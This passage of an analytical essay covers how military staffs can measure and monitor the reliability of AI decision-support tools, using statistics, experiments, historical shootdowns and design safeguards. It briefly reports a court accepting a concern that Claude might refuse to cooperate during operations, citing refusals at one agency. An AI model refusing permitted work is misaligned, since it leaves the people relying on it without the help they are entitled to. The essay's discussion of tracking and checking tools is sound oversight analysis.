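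expected success rate = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

If the tool has named the right crossing on 40 nights out of 40, its expected success rate is 41/42, or 97.6%. If it is wrong on the next night, that rate falls to 41/43, or 95.3%, and the expected failure rate almost doubles, from 2.4% to 4.7%. An officer who worries twice as much about the tool after that error is reacting about as strongly as the evidence warrants. Switching it off would probably be an overreaction.

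Recovery is slow, because the tool needs 41 further successes to get back to 97.6%, since (41 + 41)/(43 + 41) = 82/84 = 41/42. The arithmetic therefore partly justifies the familiar tendency to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Early errors also move the estimate more than late ones. After three successes the expected success rate is 80%, and one failure then cuts it to 67%.

The average also does not show how much uncertainty remains. After 40 clean nights there is a 95% chance that the true rate is above 93%, and after the failure this bound drops to 89%. Both figures depend on the uniform prior, which makes sense only if the headquarters knows nothing about the tool. If the tool had been right on 45 of 50 test nights like those in service, the headquarters could add those results to the count. The expected rate after the 40 clean nights would then be 86/92, or 93.5%, and the failure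 would reduce it by only one percentage point.

### How a good record can mislead

The formula treats the recorded nights as representative of future nights, but a headquarters can easily collect an unrepresentative sample.

The simplest case is when failures take longer to confirm than successes. A convoy that arrives will report by radio at noon, but the staff may need a week to learn what happened to one that disappears. If they enter results as they come in, the count will always be missing the most recent failures. They can avoid this by leaving each night's convoys out of the count until enough time has passed to learn of either result.

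A tool's record can be misleading if it leaves out the advice a commander overruled. Suppose a tool predicts each night which crossing will open. Over 100 nights, the commander follows it on the 60 when it agrees with the staff, and it is right on 57 of them, so its recorded success rate is 95%. The commander overrules it on the other 40 nights, and nobody records whether it was right. If it was right on 20 of those, its real success rate was 77%. The headquarters can easily fix this for predictions by writing down every one and checking each morning which crossing opened, but it can't check whether a whole plan it never carried out would have worked.

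Easy nights can inflate a record in the same way. On 36 of the 40 good nights, perhaps two of the three crossings were still under three metres of water, and the commander could have chosen the third without the tool. The tool's record on difficult nights would then be four out of four, which gives an expected rate of 5/6, or 83%. The commander needs this second figure because the difficult nights are when the tool's advice is needed.

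An opponent who adapts is worse, because the tool's good record creates the danger. Once an enemy notices that convoys follow the tool's recommendations, forging a road report is worth far more effort than it was on the first night. The headquarters can give old results less weight, for instance by reducing the weight of each result by 5% every night. Forty clean nights then count as about 17, and the expected rate of clean nights falls from 97.6% to 94.9%. This allows for gradual change but doesn't account for a forgery that nobody has tried yet.

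### When the model changes

Even an honest record of hard cases describes only the software that produced it. In 2026 the US military replaced Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which it was using in operations. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts fed data from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

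The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted the weapons exclusion partly because it did not believe today's most advanced models were reliable enough for such weapons, according to a company statement quoted by Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. After talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and gave it six months to hand over to another provider, as Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported.

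Accounts of the changeover differ. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving off the products in use in Iran operations. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven.

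On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Michael gave a narrower answer on 20 November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon therefore says it no longer uses Claude in military operations, but the date is disputed and Michael's answer does not rule out other uses.

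The exclusion could still be reversed. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August on one of two designations, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

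When a successor replaces Claude, a commander needs to know how much of Claude's record still applies. Besides the model, a decision-support tool includes data feeds, software that selects what the model sees, standing instructions, a display, and the habits of the staff. If the gauge readings reached the convoy's tool on time for 40 nights, they will probably still do so with a new model. The 40 correct crossings are weaker evidence about how the new model will perform, because it may weigh the same readings differently.

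One way to carry over part of the record is to count each old result as a fraction w of a new one. The expected rate after 40 clean nights is then (1 + 40w)/(2 + 40w), which is 50% if w is 0, 91.7% if w is 0.25, and 97.6% if w is 1. Nothing in the old record shows which value of w is right, so an officer who wants the new model to look good can choose a high one.

Replaying the old cases is better. If the headquarters stored what the tool received each evening and which crossing opened each morning, it can run the new model on the same 40 nights. A model that gets 38 right has an expected rate of 39/42, or 92.9%, before it has advised on any convoy. The stored cases therefore keep most of their value even though the old score doesn't carry over. But the new model may have been trained on published accounts of those floods, and a replay can't show how officers will react to the wording of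 its advice.

The public evidence about the replacements is much weaker. Michael said that people using Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He was defending the department's decision, and his remarks concern preference and speed, not which model is right more often.

Michael also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, since any supplier can fall behind. Using several models protects against losing one, but gives each a shorter track record. Four models with ten clean results each have an expected success rate of 11/12, or 91.7%, compared with 97.6% for one model with all 40. Replaying every case on every model would make up much of the difference.

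Models also change when the supplier and the government are not in dispute. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the appeals court found it relevant that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. Any company that trains and updates a model has similar influence, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. A headquarters should therefore record which version produced each recommendation. Otherwise, a commander reading a one-page brief cannot know which version's performance record to consult.

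The case also shows that a simple count of right and wrong answers can miss refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included the model's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A refusal at 22:00 leaves the commander without advice, so the staff should log it as a failure at that task. Forty correct answers and four refusals give an expected success rate of 41/46, or 89%.

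### A running check on errors

An average over a long record reacts slowly when a tool gets worse, whether the cause is an update, an enemy or a change in the river. Factories have the same problem with machines that drift out of adjustment. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a simple check for it, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. After each result, the staff updates one number:

S = max(0, S + x − k).

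Here x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct result, and S starts at zero. The allowance k is the error rate at which S would stay level on average if it had no floor at zero. The staff raises an alarm when S goes above a limit h.

With k = 0.1 and h = 2, each error adds 0.9 to S and each correct result subtracts 0.1. After 40 nights without an error, S is still zero because it cannot fall below zero, so those nights do not offset later errors. Suppose the tool then makes three errors in nine nights.

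| Result | Change in S | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| Three correct | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error | +0.9 | 1.5 |
| Three correct | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Error | +0.9 | 2.1 (alarm) |

The tool has been right on 46 of 49 nights, and the Bayesian estimate of its reliability is still high, at 47/51, or 92.2%. But the running check has raised an alarm because three of the last nine results were wrong. Three errors in a row would also have triggered it.

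The values of k and h determine how often false alarms occur and how long a real decline goes undetected. If errors are independent and S starts at zero, these settings give the following averages.

| True error rate | Average number of results before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 4,560 |
| 5% | about 340 |
| 10% | about 66 |
| 20% | about 19 |
| 30% | about 11 |

If a tool makes one recommendation a night and is wrong 5% of the time, it will set off an alarm about once every eleven months. If its error rate rises to 30%, the alarm will sound after about eleven nights. In that time the headquarters would send about three convoys the wrong way, which may be too many. Lowering the alarm threshold h to 1 would raise the alarm on the second of two consecutive errors, but it would also cause more false alarms.

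An alarm means that errors have become suspiciously frequent, but somebody still has to find out whether a gauge broke, the supplier changed the model, or something else went wrong. As with the Bayesian estimate, the staff need to record every result promptly, because late results delay the alarm and unrecorded ones prevent it. When a new model arrives, the staff should reset S to zero and keep the old series separate.

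### The danger of a tool that is nearly always right

A long run of correct advice can weaken the staff's own checking. If the tool is right 98% of the time and checking the river readings takes half an hour, the staff will spend an average of 25 hours to find one error. Officers who have found nothing in their last 40 checks have an understandable reason to skip the next one.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed about 33% of the faults it missed, compared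 with about 82% for those whose system had changing reliability. Constant reliability, even at the low level, seems to have been enough to make people watch for faults less closely.

Volunteers given only the monitoring task detected the failures very well, which suggested that the cause was a heavy workload. But in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (2017), a systematic review of health care and human factors studies, Lyell and Coiera also found over-reliance in people doing a single task. They argued that much depends on how hard the advice is to verify. If they are right, giving the convoy's staff fewer duties will help less than cutting the river check from half an hour to two minutes.

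Despite the paradox, a more accurate tool can be safer even if the staff stops checking it. If a tool is wrong on 10% of nights and an alert staff catches four errors in five, the headquarters acts on bad advice on 2% of nights. A tool that is wrong on 2% of nights gives the same result with no checking, and one that is wrong on 1% does better. The danger is a tool in between, accurate enough that the staff stops checking but still wrong on, say, 5% of nights. These percentages don't account for how much harm each error does, and rare errors may be the most harmful, especially if an enemy causes them.

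Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, whose warning about highly reliable AI Pfaff takes up, make a similar argument in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019). With some exceptions, they think nobody should use decision tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. They also favour giving people and software the parts of the work each does best. That is sensible where a headquarters can measure how well each performs, as with the crossings, but harder to apply to whole plans.

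Another response is to plant errors so that the people checking for them encounter them more often. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags so that screeners regularly have something to find. A headquarters could do the same in training by replacing one recommendation in ten with a wrong one and revealing it before anyone acts. This would keep officers in practice and measure how many errors they catch. It would be risky in a live operation, because the message revealing a planted error could arrive after the convoy had left. The staff would also have to keep planted errors out of the tool's record, or the running check would raise an alarm about mistakes the tool never made.

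## How officers use advice, and how design keeps the decision with them

Planting errors in a tool's advice shows how often officers catch bad advice, but not how often they reject good advice. To measure both, a headquarters has to sort its decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the commander followed it.

Suppose the convoy's commander writes down a provisional choice of crossing each evening, then reads the tool's recommendation and makes a final decision. Over 100 nights, the tool is right 80 times, with these results.

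| | Commander follows | Commander rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 70 nights | 10 nights |
| Advice wrong | 12 nights | 8 nights |

The commander relied on the tool appropriately on 78 nights. A commander who approved everything unread would have scored 80, so this total is a poor guide. Separate rates for wrong and right recommendations are better. This commander followed 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations (60%) and rejected 10 of the 80 right ones (12.5%). A commander who approved everything would have followed 100% of the wrong ones and rejected 0% of the right ones.

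On 58 of the nights, the commander had already written down the same crossing as the tool, so following the advice was only agreement. The tool was right on 50 of those nights and wrong on eight. The advice could change the commander's choice only on the other 42 nights. The tool was right on 30 of these, and the commander switched to its crossing on 20 (67%). It was wrong on the other 12, and the commander switched on four (33%). The gap suggests that the commander can partly tell good advice from bad. Calculating these percentages requires a record of the commander's provisional choice.

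### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this before-and-after design with future army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part for a very small amount of course credit. They were 45% of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course. The comparison group came from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. It consisted of the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

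Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten more aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, five of them harder to make out. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. In one condition out of nine, participants received no advice. Half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

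The researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice for the main comparison, because participants could check the advice against the picture in those rounds.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

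Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate.

The adjusted figures come from a statistical model that controls for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Their 95% intervals run from 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and from 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. They are about twice the raw percentages mainly because the model includes only trials in which the advice was wrong. Wrong advice should account for about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%, close to the adjusted 8.3%. The adjusted figures are the relevant ones for a headquarters that wants to know how often its officers will accept a bad recommendation.

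The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is much less certain, because the published trial totals don't seem to fit the method described. Kahn and her co-authors write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Advice that is right half the time should contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants are. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. That should give about 524 trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and about 262 in which the AI contradicted the cadet. The published total is 516, close to the number expected without the filter. The civilian total is also close to its unfiltered number (1,592 against 1,560).

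The table therefore seems to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who correctly answered "hostile", was then advised "hostile" and kept the answer may have been counted as rejecting correct advice because the answer didn't change. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 200 of the 229 trials counted as rejections were agreements. The researchers caution that cadets may keep an answer because they are confident in it, as well as because they distrust the software.

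Even true rejections would not show algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which means rejecting advice more than its accuracy warrants. The advice in this experiment was no more accurate than a coin toss, so a cadet who could do the task was right to ignore it, though the participants didn't know this. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched civilians. Caring about test evidence is a good habit, but here the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy.

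Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their results give little support to the role of AI exposure, since background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The civilians also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, which is close to guessing between two answers. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a group that was mostly guessing may also have been trying less hard, which the adjustment may not capture.

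The surveys were three years apart, and many students became familiar with chatbots in that time. The researchers argue that the task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding has changed little. That may be true, but a new civilian sample from 2025 would have been better evidence. The cadets were also not commanders, and none of them had a staff, an evening to think or lives at risk. The experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a tool gives no advice.

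### Experiments on the use of force

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes a larger study with serving personnel and a more realistic tool. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the tool, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed, according to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

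Willingness to approve does not show whether a decision was right. If the tool in this scenario deserved less confidence than an intelligence officer, preferring the officer was good judgement. To call that preference aversion, the researchers would need to know how accurate each source was, which the four-outcome table shows.

Software had even less influence in an Australian experiment. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, naming what the person was holding, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees made about the same decisions whether the labels were right, wrong or absent.

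The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and think this warning may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. The trainees could also see the rifle or the camera themselves. With only 81 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

These experiments give little support to the idea that military personnel automatically defer to software. But they all concern decisions about targets, and in two of them the participants could look at the object. The convoy's commander cannot see the river and has to choose between the tool's assessment and a few road reports.

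### Patriot in 2003, Vincennes in 1988

Two shootdowns often serve as real-life counterparts to these experiments. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers on automation tend to treat the Patriot case as an example of too much trust in a machine. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes as an example of too little trust. They argue that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official inquiries only partly support these accounts.

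| | Patriot battery, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A symbol for a missile heading for the battery, and no reply to the identification query | Accurate range and altitude, one misleading identification signal, and no finding on the type of aircraft |
| What the crew did | Accepted the classification and fired | Labelled the aircraft a fighter, reported that it was descending when it was climbing, and fired |
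| Time to decide | About one minute | Less than five minutes |

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's display classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered many such missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent towards its base fit them. The Patriot crew sent an identification query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power fault that its own crew could not see.

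The British board of inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training focused on recognising general threats and included little on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the crew thought a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. According to FlightGlobal, a US Central Command report described the operators as newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

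The crew acted on the machine's classification, but the board did not attribute this to gullibility. It named eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the rules of engagement and missing communications equipment, still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the crew had no full picture of the airspace to check the symbol on the screen against, so even an officer with ideal judgement would have had little reason to overrule it. Kahn and colleagues' distinction between operator bias and faulty instructions applies here. When an organisation instructs people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in the instruction.

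A Patriot also killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, lists his death as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. This matches the sequence in the Tornado case, but a database heading is much weaker evidence than a board of inquiry.

The Vincennes crew, by contrast, could not have rejected a correct identification from the Aegis system, because Aegis did not make one. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) carries an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft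 it was tracking.

One sailor did pick up a signal that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but it did not come from the airliner. The sailor had left the query aimed at the area around the airfield, so another aircraft there may have answered. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be commercial. About 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Three colleagues agreed, although the data showed it climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew had also misread its speed and bearing. Crowe himself initially told the public that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

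Crowe doubted that any single error had determined the captain's decision. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, the aircraft was heading straight for it, and nobody aboard answered the warnings. He still recommended improving the displays, including by showing directly on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

That small change would not have helped the Patriot crew, who needed a wider view of the airspace, narrower criteria in the computer, and practice with false alarms. The sailors on the Vincennes had good data but needed to be able to read it correctly under fire. General advice to trust the tools less, or to trust them more, would not have fixed either problem.

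### When a person and a tool do better together

A commander who uses a tool well should do better than either would alone. Take the 100 nights again. Suppose the commander's provisional choice was right on 59 of them, including nine of the 12 nights on which it differed from wrong advice. Suppose also that all four times the commander switched to a wrong recommendation, the crossing first chosen was open. Advice then raised the number of correct choices from 59 to 75, but following the tool every night would have given 80.

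The shortfall comes from the rejections. On ten nights the commander rejected right advice and the convoy lost a day. On eight nights the commander rejected wrong advice, but chose the right crossing on only five of them. On the other three, the right crossing was the third one, which neither the commander nor the tool had chosen. Together they were therefore right on 80 − 10 + 5 = 75 nights. A commander with the tool does better than the tool alone only when the rejections correct more errors than they introduce. This commander could have reached 89 at best, by following all the right advice and keeping the provisional choice on all nine nights when it was right and the tool was wrong.

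Experiments outside the military have mostly found similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding AI helped when people alone outperformed it, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse because they overruled it at the wrong times.

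The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI in them is old. Newer software probably makes the problem more common, since more staffs will work with tools that are better than they are at the stated task. This is a good argument for letting the tool decide alone when the question is narrow and well tested. The argument is weaker for the convoy, where the staff may have a report that never reached the software and the commander has to weigh a minefield against ten percentage points. In such cases, an officer usually needs a specific reason to overrule the tool, such as a collapsed culvert that it missed, rather than just a feeling of unease.

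### What explanations do

Explaining an AI's advice does not always help people decide when to follow it and when to reject it, though designers often hope it will. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

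Whether an AI agrees with its user may affect trust more than whether it explains itself. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave 263 civilians invented medical emergencies in which they had to choose whom to treat first. The participants then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Ratings were lower when the researchers gave no explanation. The researchers count this in favour of explanations, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

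The experiment measured trust and had no right answers to score decisions against, so it cannot show whether anyone's decisions improved. Its result on agreement is still a concern, because an officer who trusts a tool for agreeing with him will check it least when both of them are wrong, as they were on eight of the 100 nights above.

Some explanations do help, apparently by making the advice quicker to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less when the maze was hard and the explanation made an error easy to spot. Explanations did little when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. For the convoy, a link to the three gauge readings behind the estimate, with the time of each, is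 more useful than a paragraph on why the middle crossing is likely to open.

In the Israeli experiment, more detail made personnel as willing to act on the tool's information as on an officer's. That is an improvement if the tool was reliable enough to justify it, but the experiment cannot show whether the extra approvals were right.

### Recording the commander's view first

Having the commander record a provisional choice is also the easiest safeguard to add. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs, making people wait for the advice and making them ask for it, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. As a group, the three designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than showing them the advice with an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so a headquarters that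 chose software by how much users liked it would probably drop the provisional choice.

Professionals react similarly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Recording a provisional reading first seemed to make the radiologists stick to it. Those who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

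Writing down a reading first did not lengthen the task in that experiment. In the convoy's headquarters it would take the commander perhaps two minutes. Because of the side effect, the commander should also write down what would change the choice, such as a gauge showing more than a certain level. The commander can then change the choice by following their own rule, with less loss of face.

### Showing the evidence, including the evidence against

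People interpret new information in favour of what they already believe. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, found that asking people to be fair and unbiased did not prevent this, but asking whether they would have judged the same evidence in the same way if it had supported the other conclusion helped. Their participants were students with strong views on the death penalty, not military commanders, but the finding suggests what a decision-support tool should display. It should show specific evidence against the commander's current view, such as "according to two of the seven reports from the middle road, the engineers have left", because a general reminder to think critically is unlikely to work.

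An officer should also look for the case against the tool's recommendation, because software that missed a report will leave it out of the counterarguments too. One officer can spend ten minutes of a four-hour evening, about 4% of that officer's time, looking for the best reason to choose another crossing, starting from the raw reports. If the officer finds nothing night after night, the headquarters should rotate the job before the search becomes a formality.

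Designers have to decide separately how a tool should show its uncertainty alongside this evidence, because the same probability can inform or mislead officers depending on how the tool presents it.

### Offering options that really differ

A single recommendation can also narrow the search for alternatives. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots different versions of a tool for routing flights around bad weather. Some versions suggested a complete route, and others left the pilots to sketch their own. When the suggested route was poor, pilots who had seen the suggestion were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had not. The suggestion also influenced which other routes they looked at.

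NATO's rule that options must differ meaningfully also applies to options that software generates. "Middle crossing at 06:00" and "middle crossing at 06:15" both fail if the middle crossing is unusable. A useful alternative would be to send the convoy north, or to hold it at the junction until the engineers report and accept a late delivery.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), participants who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation followed wrong AI advice less often, but they also rejected more right advice. When participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion, they sometimes followed less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Decision-support software can draft a second option in seconds, but the staff has to check its route, fuel and bridge loads, which could take as long as checking the first one. It therefore makes sense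 to require a full alternative for decisions that the headquarters cannot reverse, and to leave it optional for the rest.

### Requiring a check when the stakes are high

People check automated advice more when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. Accountability for other things, such as speed of response, did not reduce these errors. A headquarters that praises staffs for quick decisions should therefore not expect them to check a tool's advice more carefully.

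A compulsory check goes further than accountability, because the order cannot go out until someone has done the check. The commander should choose the triggers in advance, for instance any route within a kilometre of a known minefield, or any plan that the convoy cannot abandon halfway. Otherwise people will use time pressure as an excuse to skip the check, even though that pressure is why the check is needed. If the river check takes half an hour and is triggered one night in five, it adds an average of six minutes a night, but the delay on the nights it is triggered is still the full half hour.

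The check must also use something other than the tool. The Patriot crew sent an identification query, but this check could not protect the Tornado, because a friendly aircraft with a fault and a hostile missile both fail to reply.

### Letting the tool abstain

A tool can also be designed to give no recommendation when its evidence is too weak. Suppose the convoy's tool withholds its advice on its 20 least certain nights, on which it would have been right eight times. It is right on 72 of the other 80 nights, so the reliability of the advice it gives rises from 80% to 90%. The headquarters gains only if the staff, working alone, gets more than eight of the 20 withheld nights right. For a commander who always follows the tool's advice when there is any, the total number of correct decisions rises from 80 to 82 if the staff gets ten of those nights right, but falls to 78 if it gets six.

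The way a tool reports that it has no recommendation also affects how well people decide. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to look for animals in photographs that an AI had passed on to them as uncertain. People did best when the researchers told them that the AI had deferred but did not reveal its guess. Showing a greyed-out "middle crossing, low confidence" may therefore be worse than showing no crossing, because it anchors the staff on an option that the tool was not confident enough to recommend.

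When the tool abstains, the decision takes as long as it would without the tool, so the tool should warn officers early, say at 19:00, that it may have no recommendation that night. The tool's record should include abstentions as well as refusals. Otherwise, the supplier could raise the reliability figure just by making the tool abstain more often.

### Practising without it

Every safeguard so far assumes that officers can still judge a crossing for themselves, but evidence from other professions suggests that this ability fades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. Their hands-on control was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display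 or recognising that an instrument had failed, and staff work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

People may lose skills within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. That fall is large enough to take seriously, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to it.

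Practice without the tool is the measure that takes the most time, because it uses a whole evening of the staff's time. A headquarters can reduce that time by using old nights with known answers. Practicing one evening in 20 gives an up-to-date figure for how well the staff does alone, which is needed to tell whether the staff improves on the tool and whether abstention helps.

### When approval becomes a formality

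Some critics think this discussion overlooks the main problem, which is that human approval becomes nominal under enough pressure. Their best argument is about volume. Shereshevsky illustrates it by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the time for each target shrinks by a factor of about 180. Scrutiny can then disappear even if no officer is biased and all of them are conscientious in the few minutes available.

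Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can together distort oversight and accountability. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that when an armed force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting, there is less room to deliberate and human judgement risks becoming procedural. An officer who pauses over one case would lower the unit's results on those measures.

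Critics can also object that the experiments didn't reproduce the pressures of real operations. Participants at West Point judged ten aircraft, and the Australian trainees watched 12 films. None of them had been awake for 20 hours, had 300 more cases waiting, or had a superior asking for the total. People who are careful with a dozen cases while researchers watch may behave differently on the thousandth. The safeguards could also weaken with repetition. A tired commander might write "middle, seems best" every evening before opening the recommendation.

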